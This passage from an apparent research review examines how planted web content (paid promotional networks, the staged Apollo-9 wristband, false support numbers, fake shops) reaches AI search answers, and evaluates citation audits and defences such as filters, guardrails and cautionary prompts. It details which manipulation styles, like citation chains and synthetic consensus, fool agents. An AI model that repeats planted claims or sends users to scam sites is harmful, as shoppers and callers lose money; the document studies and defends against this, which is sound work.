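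The team attributed cited pages to the network at three levels. The strict level counts only pages by an account in the network. The extended level adds pages whose title closely matches one of the network's articles for the same client, or whose byline names one of its accounts. The broad level adds any page that names the client, including honest reviews. The last two columns of the table come from a separate set of 14 questions and show how often answers named the client and a leading brand in the same category.

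| AI system | Strict | Extended | Broad | Answers naming the client | Answers naming the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 18% | 22% | 38% | 46% | 76% |
| Metaso | 5% | 8% | 25% | – | – |
| Gemini | 2% | 4% | 18% | 64% | 79% |
| ChatGPT | 0% | 0% | 16% | 43% | 62% |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 0% | 2% | 15% | 38% | 67% |
| 360 AI Search | 1% | 7% | 15% | 74% | 64% |
| Google AI Mode | 0% | 5% | 13% | 57% | 62% |
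| Google AI Overviews | 2% | 3% | 13% | 59% | 71% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 2% | 5% | 36% | 64% |
| All | 4.5% | 7.2% | 20% | 52% | 68% |

The paper's statement that all nine systems cite the network is too strong for ChatGPT. None of the 134 pages ChatGPT cited came from a known account or matched a known article, and the 16 percent may be genuine coverage. The team tested ChatGPT and Gemini using older models (two 2024 versions of GPT-4o, and Gemini 2.5 Flash), so those results don't apply to the current apps. Doubao is missing because it blocks access from outside mainland China.

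Clients appeared in 52 percent of answers, compared with 68 percent for the market leader, which looks like a good result for a small brand. The comparison covers only 14 questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The data are compatible with clients trailing by as much as 37 percentage points or leading by as much as 7.

The 52 percent also doesn't show that the articles caused the mentions. Tang and colleagues had no answers from before the campaigns, and they compared the clients with famous brands, not with similar small brands that hadn't paid. Some clients have independent coverage that could have earned them a mention anyway. In the set of nine questions, answers named the client 59 percent of the time when a cited page named it and 15 percent otherwise, but a popular brand would appear more often in both without paying. Another reason for doubt is that Wenxin cited the network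 far more than any other system, yet named clients less often than average. Liu and colleagues could show an effect because they invented their subjects, so no honest page could have supplied the details.

Clients with more articles were not mentioned more often, which is some evidence that the articles weren't responsible for the mentions. Across the 14 clients, the correlation between the number of promotions and the rate of mentions was −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero in so small a group. The team also checked 40 other clients, divided into four groups by number of promotions. From the group with the fewest promotions to the group with the most, answers named the clients in 11 of 30, 11 of 29, 5 of 30 and 13 of 30 cases.

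How often answers named the client depended on the category. They did so at least 79 percent of the time in five categories, including exam preparation, and at most 17 percent of the time in four, including cat food and air conditioners. Tang and colleagues can't explain the difference, and whether a category has a dominant brand doesn't account for it.

Where the articles appeared may partly explain why publishing more of them didn't help. AI systems cited 13 of the 62 Baijiahao accounts that had promoted the clients in the nine questions, but only 4 of the 391 on Bilibili. Another hundred articles on a site that an AI system rarely uses would add little. A few well-placed pages may also be enough, as they were in the data-void experiments, so that further pages make no difference. Under either explanation, the first few articles could still have had an effect.

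A bicycle maker's campaign shows how differently AI systems can treat the same claim. Since June 2024, 188 accounts had published 1,185 promotions for the company, many of which claimed that road-bike brands have a traditional hierarchy of "one king and four queens", with the company as king. Wenxin repeated the hierarchy in two of three runs, and Gemini repeated it from an article by one of the accounts. Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the company's title to commercial promotion.

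The network had less success hiding bad news. When the team asked whether a stock-advisory client was reliable, 19 of 25 answers mentioned that regulators had penalised the client, although a fifth of the answers cited an article from the network defending it. The network had more success promoting firms in its own industry. When the team asked which GEO firms were good, 21 of 25 answers named at least one that the network advertises.

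### The Apollo-9 wristband

On March 15, 2026, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, showed how such a service works during its annual prime-time consumer-rights gala. An industry insider had made up a smart wristband, the Apollo-9, in a single afternoon, according to China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026). Its supposed features included quantum-entanglement sensors and a blood glucose monitor that didn't break the skin, China Daily reports. The insider used special software to produce more than ten fake articles, and within days two AI models ranked the wristband highly, according to Caixin Global. One chatbot recommended it to people who asked for a smart wristband and praised its "black hole-level battery life", according to The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026).

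Those people hadn't asked about the Apollo-9 by name, so the articles had to compete with pages about real wristbands. That makes the result more impressive than Germain's hot dog ranking. But the demonstration was staged for television, which was likely to feature a success, so it doesn't show how often other attempts fail.

According to a personal blog by aritang, AI models now correctly identify the Apollo-9 as a fake, but only because coverage of the broadcast has become the main material about it. The blog also reports that a Bilibili user successfully repeated the trick the next day with another invented product. This is weak evidence, though it makes sense that news coverage would fill one data void and leave the others open.

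The broadcast had used ranked lists as its example, and the network then published fewer of them. On the main Bilibili accounts, titles with rankings fell from 50 percent of promotions in December 2025 to 18 percent in September 2026. Titles built around a buyer's question rose from 14 to 22 percent, and other formats, such as product news, took up the rest. The number of accounts publishing promotions each month didn't fall.

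The timing alone doesn't prove that the broadcast caused the change, since clients may have wanted different articles anyway. The bicycle maker's campaign kept using rankings until the end of August. In the first days of September, when China's internet regulator published a bulletin that named malicious GEO, 71 of the campaign's 80 new promotions took other forms. Some of the new articles warned readers that rankings and AI answers were misleading, then explained the client's "real" standing. A filter that looks for ranked lists would have missed these articles.

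### False support numbers, login pages and shops

Scammers also want AI answers to send them victims. In September 2026, the Israeli security researchers Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz published findings on false customer-service numbers, known as Dark Sourcery. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks an AI how to cancel a flight. The answer includes a phone number that scammers have planted online. The number leads to a professional-sounding call centre that offers to help, then charges far more than the airline would.

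The researchers built a system to detect these campaigns and found active ones against 374 brands, including Lufthansa, Airbnb and Wells Fargo. Thousands of new posts appear every day on social networks and on government and university websites, whose reputation presumably helps the posts rank. This is strong evidence that the posts are planted, since a false phone number for an airline doesn't appear on thousands of pages by accident. But the count of targeted brands doesn't measure how many answers contained a false number or how many people called one.

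The researchers also reported the problem to the AI companies. Google replied that its programme for rewarding people who find security flaws doesn't cover misleading AI answers. OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible" because answers vary between queries, though an answer that appears only some of the time can still cost a caller money.

In June 2026, Netcraft, a company that sells protection against online fraud, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity ordinary questions about how to log in to accounts with large banks and retailers. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026) reports that 1.7 percent of the 2,905 answers, or about 49, contained malicious links, which made up 0.28 percent of all 20,706 links. Perplexity returned the most malicious links. The first link in one Copilot answer was a fake Wells Fargo login page.

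In 2025, Netcraft found that 34 percent of the sites AI models gave for brands didn't belong to the brand. The 2026 figure of 1.7 percent isn't directly comparable, because it counts only live pages under an attacker's control, while many of the addresses in the earlier test were ones the models had made up and nobody was using. Netcraft takes the newer results as confirmation that criminals use GEO. The results show that criminals' pages reach AI answers, but a phishing page written to fool people could be retrieved even if nobody had optimized it for AI models.

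Podqi, which sells counterfeit protection to brands, found higher rates when it tested shopping questions. In September 2026, it asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about 151 brands, including Birkenstock and Le Creuset, and collected 6,795 answers over two rounds. The questions covered where to buy a brand's products, alternative sellers and regional websites. Risky sites appeared in 15 percent of Perplexity's answers, 8 percent of ChatGPT's and 4 percent of Gemini's, according to Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*.

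Podqi counted a site as risky if it impersonated a brand, appeared to sell counterfeits or was an abandoned domain. Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, explains that the count included answers that mentioned a site only to warn against it. Of the answers with a risky site, 57 percent recommended shopping there, 34 percent mentioned it without a warning and 9 percent advised against it. About 9 percent of all answers included a risky site, so roughly one answer in 20 recommended one. ChatGPT warned users most often, in 24 percent of its answers that included a risky site.

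These broad definitions help explain why Podqi's rate is much higher than Netcraft's, and Podqi's choice of brands and questions probably does too. Large brands had about half the rate of small ones, and questions about international delivery and regional sites led to risky addresses 16 percent of the time. The overall rate fell from 12 to 7 percent between the two rounds, so a figure from September may already be out of date. Podqi wrote the questions itself and didn't measure how many real shoppers followed a link or lost money.

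It is often unclear whether anyone set out to influence the AI system. In June 2026 the scam-checking service Ask Silver found copies of the websites of two British retailers, Russell & Bromley and Dunelm, in ChatGPT's shopping results (TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) warned shoppers). The fake shops offered discounts of up to 80 percent, took customers' payment details and delivered nothing. Anna Jones of Ask Silver told the Guardian that someone "might" have poisoned the model on purpose (Shah, 2026, *ChatGPT shopping results hijacked by cloned retail websites*). But the scammers may have been targeting ordinary search engines, with ChatGPT picking up the same pages.

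Some wrong answers don't involve a fraudster. For several months in 2026, people wrote to the news site 404 Media for help with their technology problems. Its staff saw a few conversations in which ChatGPT had suggested the site, though nobody appears to have planted the suggestion. Koebler (2026), in *ChatGPT Keeps Telling People 404 Media Can Solve Their Tech Support Problems*, blames the many unwanted requests on the lack of customer service at big technology companies. The newsroom received dozens of messages but couldn't estimate how often ChatGPT made the mistake, according to EconoTimes' *ChatGPT Pointed Some Tech Support Seekers to 404 Media, Outlet Says* (2026).

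Podqi's results include similar errors. The chatbots sometimes made up regional shops for brands that had none, and Perplexity called an unrelated site the official store of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were genuine. A fraudster can exploit such mistakes by buying an abandoned domain that a chatbot has recommended and opening a fake shop there.

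## What source links and readers' checks can catch

AI search usually puts links beside its recommendations, so a shopper can open them before buying. The shopper can check whether the linked page exists, whether it supports the sentence beside the link, and whether it is credible.

Suppose an answer states that the Norvane, a fictional travel kettle, came first in a safety test of twelve models. The link works and leads to a page that reports this result. But the manufacturer's marketing department wrote the page, and the test never took place.

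| Check | Result for the kettle answer | What the check can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Does the page exist? | Yes | An address that the model made up |
| Does it support the sentence? | Yes | A claim that the model added or changed |
| Does it deserve belief? | No | A claim that somebody planted |

An audit that only compares answers with their sources would pass this answer. It would also pass one that accurately repeats a paid network's article.

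### Whether the page supports the sentence

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 for *Measuring Google AI Overviews* and collected 7,583 Overviews. They used a language model to split the Overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the pages its Overview cited. The cited pages supported 89 percent of the claims, did not mention 7 percent, contradicted 2.7 percent, and disagreed with each other about the rest. One Overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, although a page it cited explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

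The 11 percent figure for unsupported claims probably overstates Google's errors. The researchers couldn't read social media posts or videos. If those sources supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the figure would fall to about 5.3 percent. Some weather pages had also changed by the time the researchers saved them.

A later audit of health questions found much worse results. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 questions to Google in September 2026 and got Overviews for 96 percent. They estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7 percent of the linked statements they could check, plus or minus about 12 percentage points. A fifth of all statements were factual claims with no link. One Overview included advice for a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the cited pages contained that advice.

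The subject alone doesn't explain the gap, because the pages supported 95 percent of the health claims in Xu and colleagues' earlier audit. But that audit included only 74 health Overviews, all on trending topics, while Agnoli and colleagues used long, detailed questions from a test for medical chatbots. Xu and colleagues also accepted support from any page the Overview cited, whereas Agnoli and colleagues seem to have required it from a page linked to the specific statement. The stricter test is closer to what a reader does by clicking the link beside a sentence.

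### Whether the page deserves belief

Xu and colleagues also compared the sites' credibility using published ratings from 0 to 1. Sites cited in Overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all sites on the first page of ordinary results. The top three ordinary results, which people are most likely to read, scored slightly higher than the Overviews' sources. The ratings covered only about 60 percent of the cited pages and would probably leave out a new site set up to plant a claim. A site's rating also can't show whether someone has planted a comment on an otherwise reliable site.

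*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared Overviews with ordinary results for 11,500 queries in December 2025. On average, 18 percent of the pages found in either list were in both. In a separate set of questions about American politicians, 11.4 percent of the Overviews' rated sources had questionable credibility, compared with 10.6 percent for ordinary results. The difference is small and about half of the sources had no rating, though the researchers find the result concerning.

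One of their examples shows why counting links isn't enough. Hours before Jake Paul fought Anthony Joshua, an Overview declared Paul the winner. It cited several sources, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, made that claim.

AI search tools cite some pages written by language models. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four of these tools 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Detection software classified about 16 percent of the cited pages it could read as AI-written. The share was about 28 percent for Copilot, 15 percent for Gemini, 9 percent for Perplexity and 7 percent for ChatGPT.

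The real share may be higher. The detector flagged none of 200 human-written texts in a test, but it missed 31 percent of articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written. If it missed the same proportion here, the overall figure would be about 23 percent. AI-written text isn't necessarily false, and some of these pages were on government sites. But a reader who opens one may find a claim that no human author checked.

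Opening a link can also be dangerous. In late 2024, Luo and colleagues tested seven AI search tools with 100 sets of keywords taken from known malicious websites. Grok cited a malicious site without a warning for 41 sets and ChatGPT for 12. When the researchers turned the keywords into ordinary questions, Grok did so for 44 and ChatGPT for 5. They chose queries that pointed towards malicious sites, so these rates are far higher than an ordinary user would have seen. The companies have since replaced the models.

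### Links found after writing

A system can write its answer from the retrieved pages and cite them as it goes, or it can write the answer first and then look for pages that match each sentence. Maarten de Rijke, who studies information retrieval at the University of Amsterdam, says in Communications of the ACM's *In Search of Better Search* that models often write the answer first.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the page supports the statement, and faithful only if the page also helped to produce it. If a model states from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then links to any page that confirms it, the citation is correct but not faithful.

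A link that the system finds after writing a claim can still be useful if the page offers independent evidence, but it doesn't show where the claim came from. If a planted page supplied the claim, the system might link to a more respectable page that repeats it, and the reader would never see the planted one. A search for matching text is also likely to favour pages that agree with the claim over pages that refute it.

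Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a model can be made to cite a different passage. They had a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, answer questions from five passages and cite one for each sentence. They then copied four words from a sentence of the answer into a passage that the sentence hadn't cited, and ran the question again. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman television episode.

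The citation moved to the altered passage for 9 to 15 percent of sentences on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 3 percent on a set based on web pages. Three versions of the model that other teams had trained to search, using rewards for correct answers, did no better. Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful. This slightly overstates the result, because they measured how often planted words could move a citation, and ordinary pages may rarely contain such a close match.

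An answer that appears to come from a model's sources can also come partly from its memory. *Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, now an old model, by giving it search snippets and asking it to rank well-known products such as family cars. On average, 16 percent of the names it listed did not appear in any of the snippets. Toyota was missing from the snippets in 6 percent of cases and Infiniti in 73 percent.

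The snippets mattered more for lesser-known names, such as family law firms in Toronto. Swapping two names wherever they appeared in the snippets moved entries by an average of 4.6 places, compared with 2.6 for well-known names. A citation is therefore more likely to be faithful when the subject is obscure, which is also when planted pages work best. The Norvane link could lead to the page that produced the answer even though that page is false.

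In the health audit, whether the sources supported an Overview was almost unrelated to how well it met standards written by doctors (correlation 0.01). Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Google's model may rely mainly on memory, that the sources may be out of date, or that the system may add links after writing the answer, but they couldn't test these explanations.

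### How often readers check

Readers rarely open the sources. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the browsing records of 900 American adults from March 2025. People clicked a cited source in about 1 percent of visits to a page with an AI Overview. They clicked an ordinary result in 8 percent of those visits, compared with 15 percent when there was no Overview. They ended their browsing session in 26 percent of visits with an Overview and 16 percent of visits without one.

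The researchers counted only the first three sources in each Overview, and they collected the result pages several weeks after people had searched. The records also don't show whether the Overviews caused the difference, because questions that produce an Overview may need fewer clicks anyway. Xu and colleagues cite better evidence of cause from a randomised field experiment, in which Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38 percent without making users more satisfied.

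A search can succeed without a click. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) describes a change to a search engine's ranking that increased clicks but reduced the estimated number of people who found what they needed without clicking. But someone who believed the Norvane answer and left satisfied could also look like a success in such data.

People who do click may not be looking for errors. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) found that users of Asta, an AI research tool, were slightly more likely to click citation links in reports that a language model had rated as high quality. If they had clicked mainly to check doubtful claims, they should have clicked more in the weaker reports. The correlation was very weak, though (0.026).

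Links may increase trust even when nobody opens them. Agnoli and colleagues cite earlier research in which people trusted AI answers more if they included citations. Other studies they cite found that people generally prefer AI answers to ordinary results because the answers are quick and clear, though this doesn't show that people believe them more. Xu and colleagues mention an experiment with mock search pages in which AI summaries changed people's attitudes and their support for policies. None of these studies directly measured whether people would believe a planted claim more readily in a summary than in a list of links.

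If 1 percent of readers open a source and half of those who do recognise a planted page, one reader in 200 catches it. The half is a guess, and is probably too high for a well-made page.

Asking the AI system to check its own source can make things worse. When Luo and colleagues entered the addresses of malicious sites that had appeared only in the tools' source lists, Grok cited the site without a warning in 40 of 57 cases and ChatGPT in 18 of 53. Repeating the original question isn't an independent check either. When Grossman and colleagues ran the same query twice at the same time, the two Overviews shared about two thirds of their sources. The kettle buyer would do better to look for the supposed test on the laboratory's own website.

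These studies don't show whether warnings change what readers do. An experiment could show people the same planted answer with no warning, with a general notice that AI makes mistakes, or with a specific note that the seller wrote the source. Researchers could count how many people opened the link, believed the claim or chose the product. They would also need to test the warnings on honest answers, since a warning that makes people distrust everything isn't much use. A trial like this is practical, because the Washington Post ran a similar one before launching its AI search feature, randomly assigning readers to see either ordinary results or an AI answer above them. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses data from 37,561 of those readers.

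### Data that could test the companies' reply

AI companies can reply that most answers are accurate and free of spam. Google says Overviews show information "backed up by top web results" and generally don't hallucinate as other language-model products might. An audit by Xu and colleagues partly supports this. They found that the cited pages supported every claim in 42 percent of the Overviews they could check. But the audit measured agreement with sources, so it can't show how many answers were free of planted text.

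A high average can also hide a serious problem. If one answer in 10,000 repeated a planted claim, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample the size of that audit would be:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁷⁵⁸³ ≈ 0.53

Researchers would therefore miss the problem almost half the time. They would need to check about 30,000 answers for a 95 percent chance of seeing even one case. Yet Google reports more than two billion monthly users of Overviews, and if each saw one a month, 200,000 of them would receive a planted claim. Those cases might be concentrated on a few products, with nearly every answer about those products wrong.

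A better test would start with a random sample of real questions and a separate sample of rare questions about products, health and money. Outsiders can't draw either sample because real AI search logs aren't public, as Liu and colleagues point out. Auditors would also need the text the model received, including pages it didn't cite, and time to find out who published it. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (2026) adds that auditors should run each question at least twice on the same occasion. Otherwise they can't separate a real change in the sources from ordinary variation between runs.

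Xu and colleagues ask companies to give independent researchers this kind of access through data-sharing agreements or tools built for audits. People's questions can be very private, so a company might have to let auditors study the logs on its own computers instead of handing them over.

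## Filters, warnings and extra checking

An AI company can try to keep planted text out of its answers without waiting for outside audits or redesigning its search product. It can block some sites, screen the text a search returns, or tell the model to be more careful. Researchers have tested all three, and the ones that help also have drawbacks.

### Blocking user-generated sites

An agent that never reads Reddit won't see a comment planted there. To measure what an agent would lose without such sites, Zhang and colleagues ran Co-STORM on their 176 questions with and without access to eight sites, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia.

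| | All sites | Eight sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Pages retrieved per question | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| Citations per report | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| Words per report | 547 | 514 |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| Diversity of sources (0 to 1) | 0.604 | 0.585 |

Co-STORM didn't search more to replace the missing pages, but the quality score hardly changed. The paper's abstract still says blocking degrades the reports, because the researchers distrust their score. A small language model scored each report for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and they think its scores mainly reflect how well GPT-4o-mini writes. A report on cancelling Xfinity can be tidy and relevant but lack the one tip from a customer who managed to cancel. The diversity measure compares embeddings, so it may also miss much of the difference between a first-person account and a company's help page.

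That is a good reason to doubt the score, but it doesn't measure the loss. A better test would be to ask people who had tried to cancel which report was more useful. The loss could also be larger for OmniThink, which retrieves fewer pages and gets a larger share of them from user-generated sites.

A fixed list of sites also has gaps. It leaves out small forums and hacked websites, and it would not have covered Germain's hot dog page or the hot tub statements on other companies' sites.

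### Looking for suspicious text

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, so ordinary prose scores low and random words score high:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token)

A perplexity of 20 means that, on average, the next token was as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Filtering out high-perplexity text works against attacks that use a program to search for character strings that raise a passage's ranking, because those strings are often gibberish.

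GPT-4o-mini wrote the planted comments in the Reddit experiments, and its sentences were smoother than those of most Reddit users. When Zhang and colleagues compared 300 snippets containing planted text with 300 honest ones of similar length, the planted ones had lower perplexity on average. The usual filter, which removes high-perplexity text, would therefore tend to discard honest comments and keep planted ones.

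Their measure of detection, AUROC, is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen planted snippet as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The best of three methods reached 0.675, but only when *low* perplexity was treated as suspicious. Filters normally treat high perplexity as suspicious, which would give a score of 0.325, worse than guessing. Reversing the filter wouldn't help much, because it would still get about one pair in three wrong. It would also penalise people who write well, and an attacker could probably get past it by adding a few typos.

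Ready-made guardrails, which are separate models or checks that screen a chatbot's text, did little better. In *Counter-GEO-Bench*, Zheng, Zhao and Yang (2026) tested three in September on 247 questions, each with five web pages, one of them rewritten to include a false claim. Without a guardrail, the attack success rate averaged 55.7 percent across three open models, counting answers that hedged or also gave the truth as half a success. IBM's Granite Guardian lowered the rate by 1.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 lowered it by 3.2. Both look mainly for harmful or forbidden content, which doesn't include politely worded false claims about products. They flagged fewer than 1 percent of the passages from the rewritten pages.

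The third guardrail, from Nvidia, has the model check whether the retrieved passages support its answer. An answer that repeats a planted claim can pass this check because the planted passage supports it, as the Norvane page supported the false answer about kettle safety. With one model, the check rejected 3.2 percent of answers when a false page was present and 4.9 percent when all the pages were honest. With another, it rejected 98.4 percent of answers based on honest pages.

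A company could instead have a language model judge every retrieved snippet. Zhang and colleagues calculated that screening only user-generated pages would increase model calls by 7 to 11 percent, and screening every page would increase them by 33 to 61 percent. They did not calculate how much planted text this would catch. They also considered training a cheaper detector, but nobody had a labelled collection of planted and honest comments to train it on.

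### Comparing finished reports

A company might hope to spot a manipulated report because it looks odd. Zhang and colleagues compared each report that named an invented product with the report the same agent wrote on the same question when no text was planted. As a baseline, they compared clean reports on different questions about the same topic.

| Average similarity (embeddings) | Manipulated and clean report, same question | Two clean reports, same topic |
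|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 0.857 | 0.723 |
| STORM | 0.889 | 0.796 |
| OmniThink | 0.858 | 0.758 |

The manipulated reports were closer to their clean versions than clean reports were to each other, partly because the clean reports being compared answered different questions. Two clean reports on the same question would have been a fairer baseline, and might have been more alike than the pairs in either column. Manipulation would still be hard to detect, because the attack changes perhaps one sentence in a 500-word report, and the agent writes that sentence in the same style as the rest. A real system also has no clean version to compare with, because producing one would require knowing which page to leave out.

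### Telling the model to be careful

The cheapest defence is a paragraph of instructions. Chen and colleagues wrote one from the guidance of OWASP, an organisation that publishes advice on software security. It ranks types of evidence in five tiers, requires two or three independent sources before the agent accepts a claim, and warns that any web page may be hostile. They tried it on three models in SearchGEO. Each cell shows the attack success rate without and then with the prompt:

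| | All attacks | Forged authority | Synthetic consensus | Citation chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% → 6.1% | 25.0% → 4.5% | 29.5% → 6.8% | 45.5% → 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% → 12.9% | 22.7% → 18.2% | 34.1% → 13.6% | 61.4% → 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% → 24.6% | 27.3% → 25.0% | 72.7% → 54.5% | 65.9% → 68.2% |

MiniMax M2.7 improved a great deal. Gemini 3 Flash improved less than its overall figure suggests, because 8 of the 18 attacks it newly resisted used hidden evidence, which was never one of the more effective methods. Its small rise on citation chains amounts to one question out of 44. With the prompt in place, citation chains were the most successful attack on all three models, probably because they supply several sources that look separate, which is what the prompt calls for.

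Bi and colleagues tested a similar prompt on all ten agents in HAE-GEO. It told them to be wary of unfamiliar brands, to verify important claims independently and to watch for sources that only seem to agree. These are the results for four of the agents, again without and then with the prompt:

| Agent's model | Fooled by a direct claim | Fooled by apparent corroboration | Extra tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
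| Kimi K3 | 37.5% → 10.9% | 35.9% → 18.8% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% → 17.2% | 51.6% → 33.3% | 52% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 33.3% → 33.3% | 46.8% → 42.9% | 28% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 59.4% → 54.7% | 65.1% → 46.8% | 18% |

Across the ten agents, the prompt raised token use by 24.5 percent on average and added about two searches or page openings per question. The extra work had almost no benefit for GPT-5.6-sol.

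The prompt raised strict independent checking from about 2 to 17 percent of exposed runs, but agents still endorsed a fake brand in 28.6 percent of such runs at the simplest level and 38.6 percent at the most elaborate. In Bi and colleagues' data, there were 23 runs with the prompt in which an agent accepted a fake brand and later found independent evidence about it, and the agent dropped the brand in 17 of them. Bi and colleagues conclude that checking rarely led agents to recover, but these few runs suggest that checking after a mistake usually worked. The problem seems to be that agents hardly ever did it.

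Checking can also fail when the model treats repetition as confirmation. The small model that Boots tested marked an unsupported statement as verified in 75 percent of cases where its only evidence was the same report repeated.

The cautious answers scored lower for usefulness with all ten models, by 0.01 to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 2. Some of this loss may not be real, because the judge wasn't told which pages were planted and seems to have given credit for detailed recommendations that came from them. Without the cautionary prompt, it rated every model's answers as more useful when planted pages were present than when the search results were clean. With clean results, the prompt didn't change the average usefulness score.

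Reasoning, which had lowered the fooled rate for two of these models on its own, also helped when Bi and colleagues combined it with the cautionary prompt:

| | Neither | Prompt only | Reasoning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 47.8% | 30.1% | 38.1% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 50.3% | 43.3% | 34.2% | 23.5% |

Together, the two defences cut the rate by more than half, and each reduced it further when added to the other. But more than one in five exposed answers still recommended a brand that didn't exist. Similarly, in *SafeGEO*, simple defences for recommendation agents reduced the promotion of flawed products by up to 39.2 percentage points, but it stayed above the level without manipulation.

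### Training a filter on manipulated pages

General guardrails may fail because they weren't trained on this kind of text. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained a small detector on pairs of rewritten pages. Both pages in a pair had clearer structure and more authoritative wording than the original, but only one contained a false claim. The detector turns each passage into a vector and blocks the passage if its vector is close enough to the average vector for a known type of manipulation.

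This lowered the attack success rate from 55.7 percent to about 29 percent, while answer quality barely changed, from 4.49 to 4.48 out of 5. It worked at least as well when a different model had written the false pages. The detector can't check whether a claim is true, so it presumably relies on how false pages present their claims, such as with fake citations. A real review with one brand name swapped, as in Luo and Chen's test, would contain far fewer of these signs.

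Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, took on pages that someone has rewritten for AI search without changing the facts. Their system, GEO Defender, starts with a small model that re-ranks ten retrieved pages and passes on the top five. For each page d, training adjusts a correction:

r(d) = log(new ranking probability of d / old ranking probability of d)

Training raises r for the original version of a page and for another honest page, relative to the rewritten version. It also penalises any difference in r between the two honest pages, so that raising r for one doesn't lower it for the other.

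The model that writes the answer then gets a list of rules about which sources to use. Another model drafted these rules by comparing the defence's successes with its failures, in which it had let a rewritten page through or rejected honest ones. The researchers built the whole system from only 36 examples.

They tested it on 616 cases with five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and seven rewriting methods, four of which weren't in the examples. The models cited the rewritten page in 50.3 percent of answers without a defence, 47.0 percent with a general warning in the prompt and 6.2 percent with GEO Defender. The results for GPT-5.5 show what each part contributed:

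| GPT-5.5 | Answers citing the rewritten page | Honest pages cited, relative to clean search results |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.5% | 89.7% |
| General warning | 36.4% | 71.7% |
| Re-ranking only | 10.1% | 98.8% |
| Rules only | 10.4% | 78.0% |
| Both | 5.0% | 86.7% |

Re-ranking alone accounted for most of the improvement, with almost no loss of honest citations. Adding the rules halved the remaining rate, but GPT-5.5 then cited fewer honest pages too. Across the five models, a judge rated the defended answers about as good on average as answers from clean results, though it rated about a quarter of them worse and a quarter better.

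Li and colleagues count an attack as successful if the answer cites the rewritten page, even though the page's facts are unchanged, so the 6.2 percent figure is not a rate of false answers. The rewriting also may not have improved these pages' ranking much. Without a defence, they reached the top five 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a page picked at random from ten. GEO Defender therefore seems to push these pages well below ordinary ones, which is more than is needed to cancel an unfair advantage. If the testing laboratory hired someone to make its kettle report easier for AI search to find, the report could drop out of answers along with the seller's page.

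### When planted pages are rare

Li and colleagues also tried a perplexity filter, which flagged 15 of the 616 rewritten pages and 252 of the 5,544 honest ones. About 94 percent of the pages it flagged were honest, in a test where one page in ten was rewritten. Planted pages are probably much rarer than that on most subjects, so even a good filter would discard mostly honest pages.

Suppose a filter catches 90 percent of planted pages and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest ones. If b is the share of retrieved pages that are planted, then:

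share of discarded pages that are planted = 0.9b / (0.9b + 0.05(1 − b))

For every 100,000 pages retrieved, the filter would discard:

| Planted share | Planted pages discarded | Honest pages discarded | Share of discarded pages that are planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |

If one page in 1,000 is planted, the system loses about 55 honest pages for each planted page it catches. To reduce that to about one, the filter would have to flag only 0.1 percent of honest pages while still catching 90 percent of planted ones.

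Losing 5 percent of honest pages does little harm when ten good pages answer a question. It matters much more when only one does, and planted text works best on those questions. A company could limit the damage by ranking suspicious pages lower instead of deleting them. It could also use the filter only where manipulation is common, such as in product recommendations, because a flag is more likely to be correct when a higher share of pages are planted.

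The 5 percent of honest pages that a filter removes won't be a random sample, because manipulated pages often contain statistics, citations and an authoritative tone, and so do careful reports. A filter that treats those features as warning signs could remove the laboratory's kettle report and keep a careless blog post.

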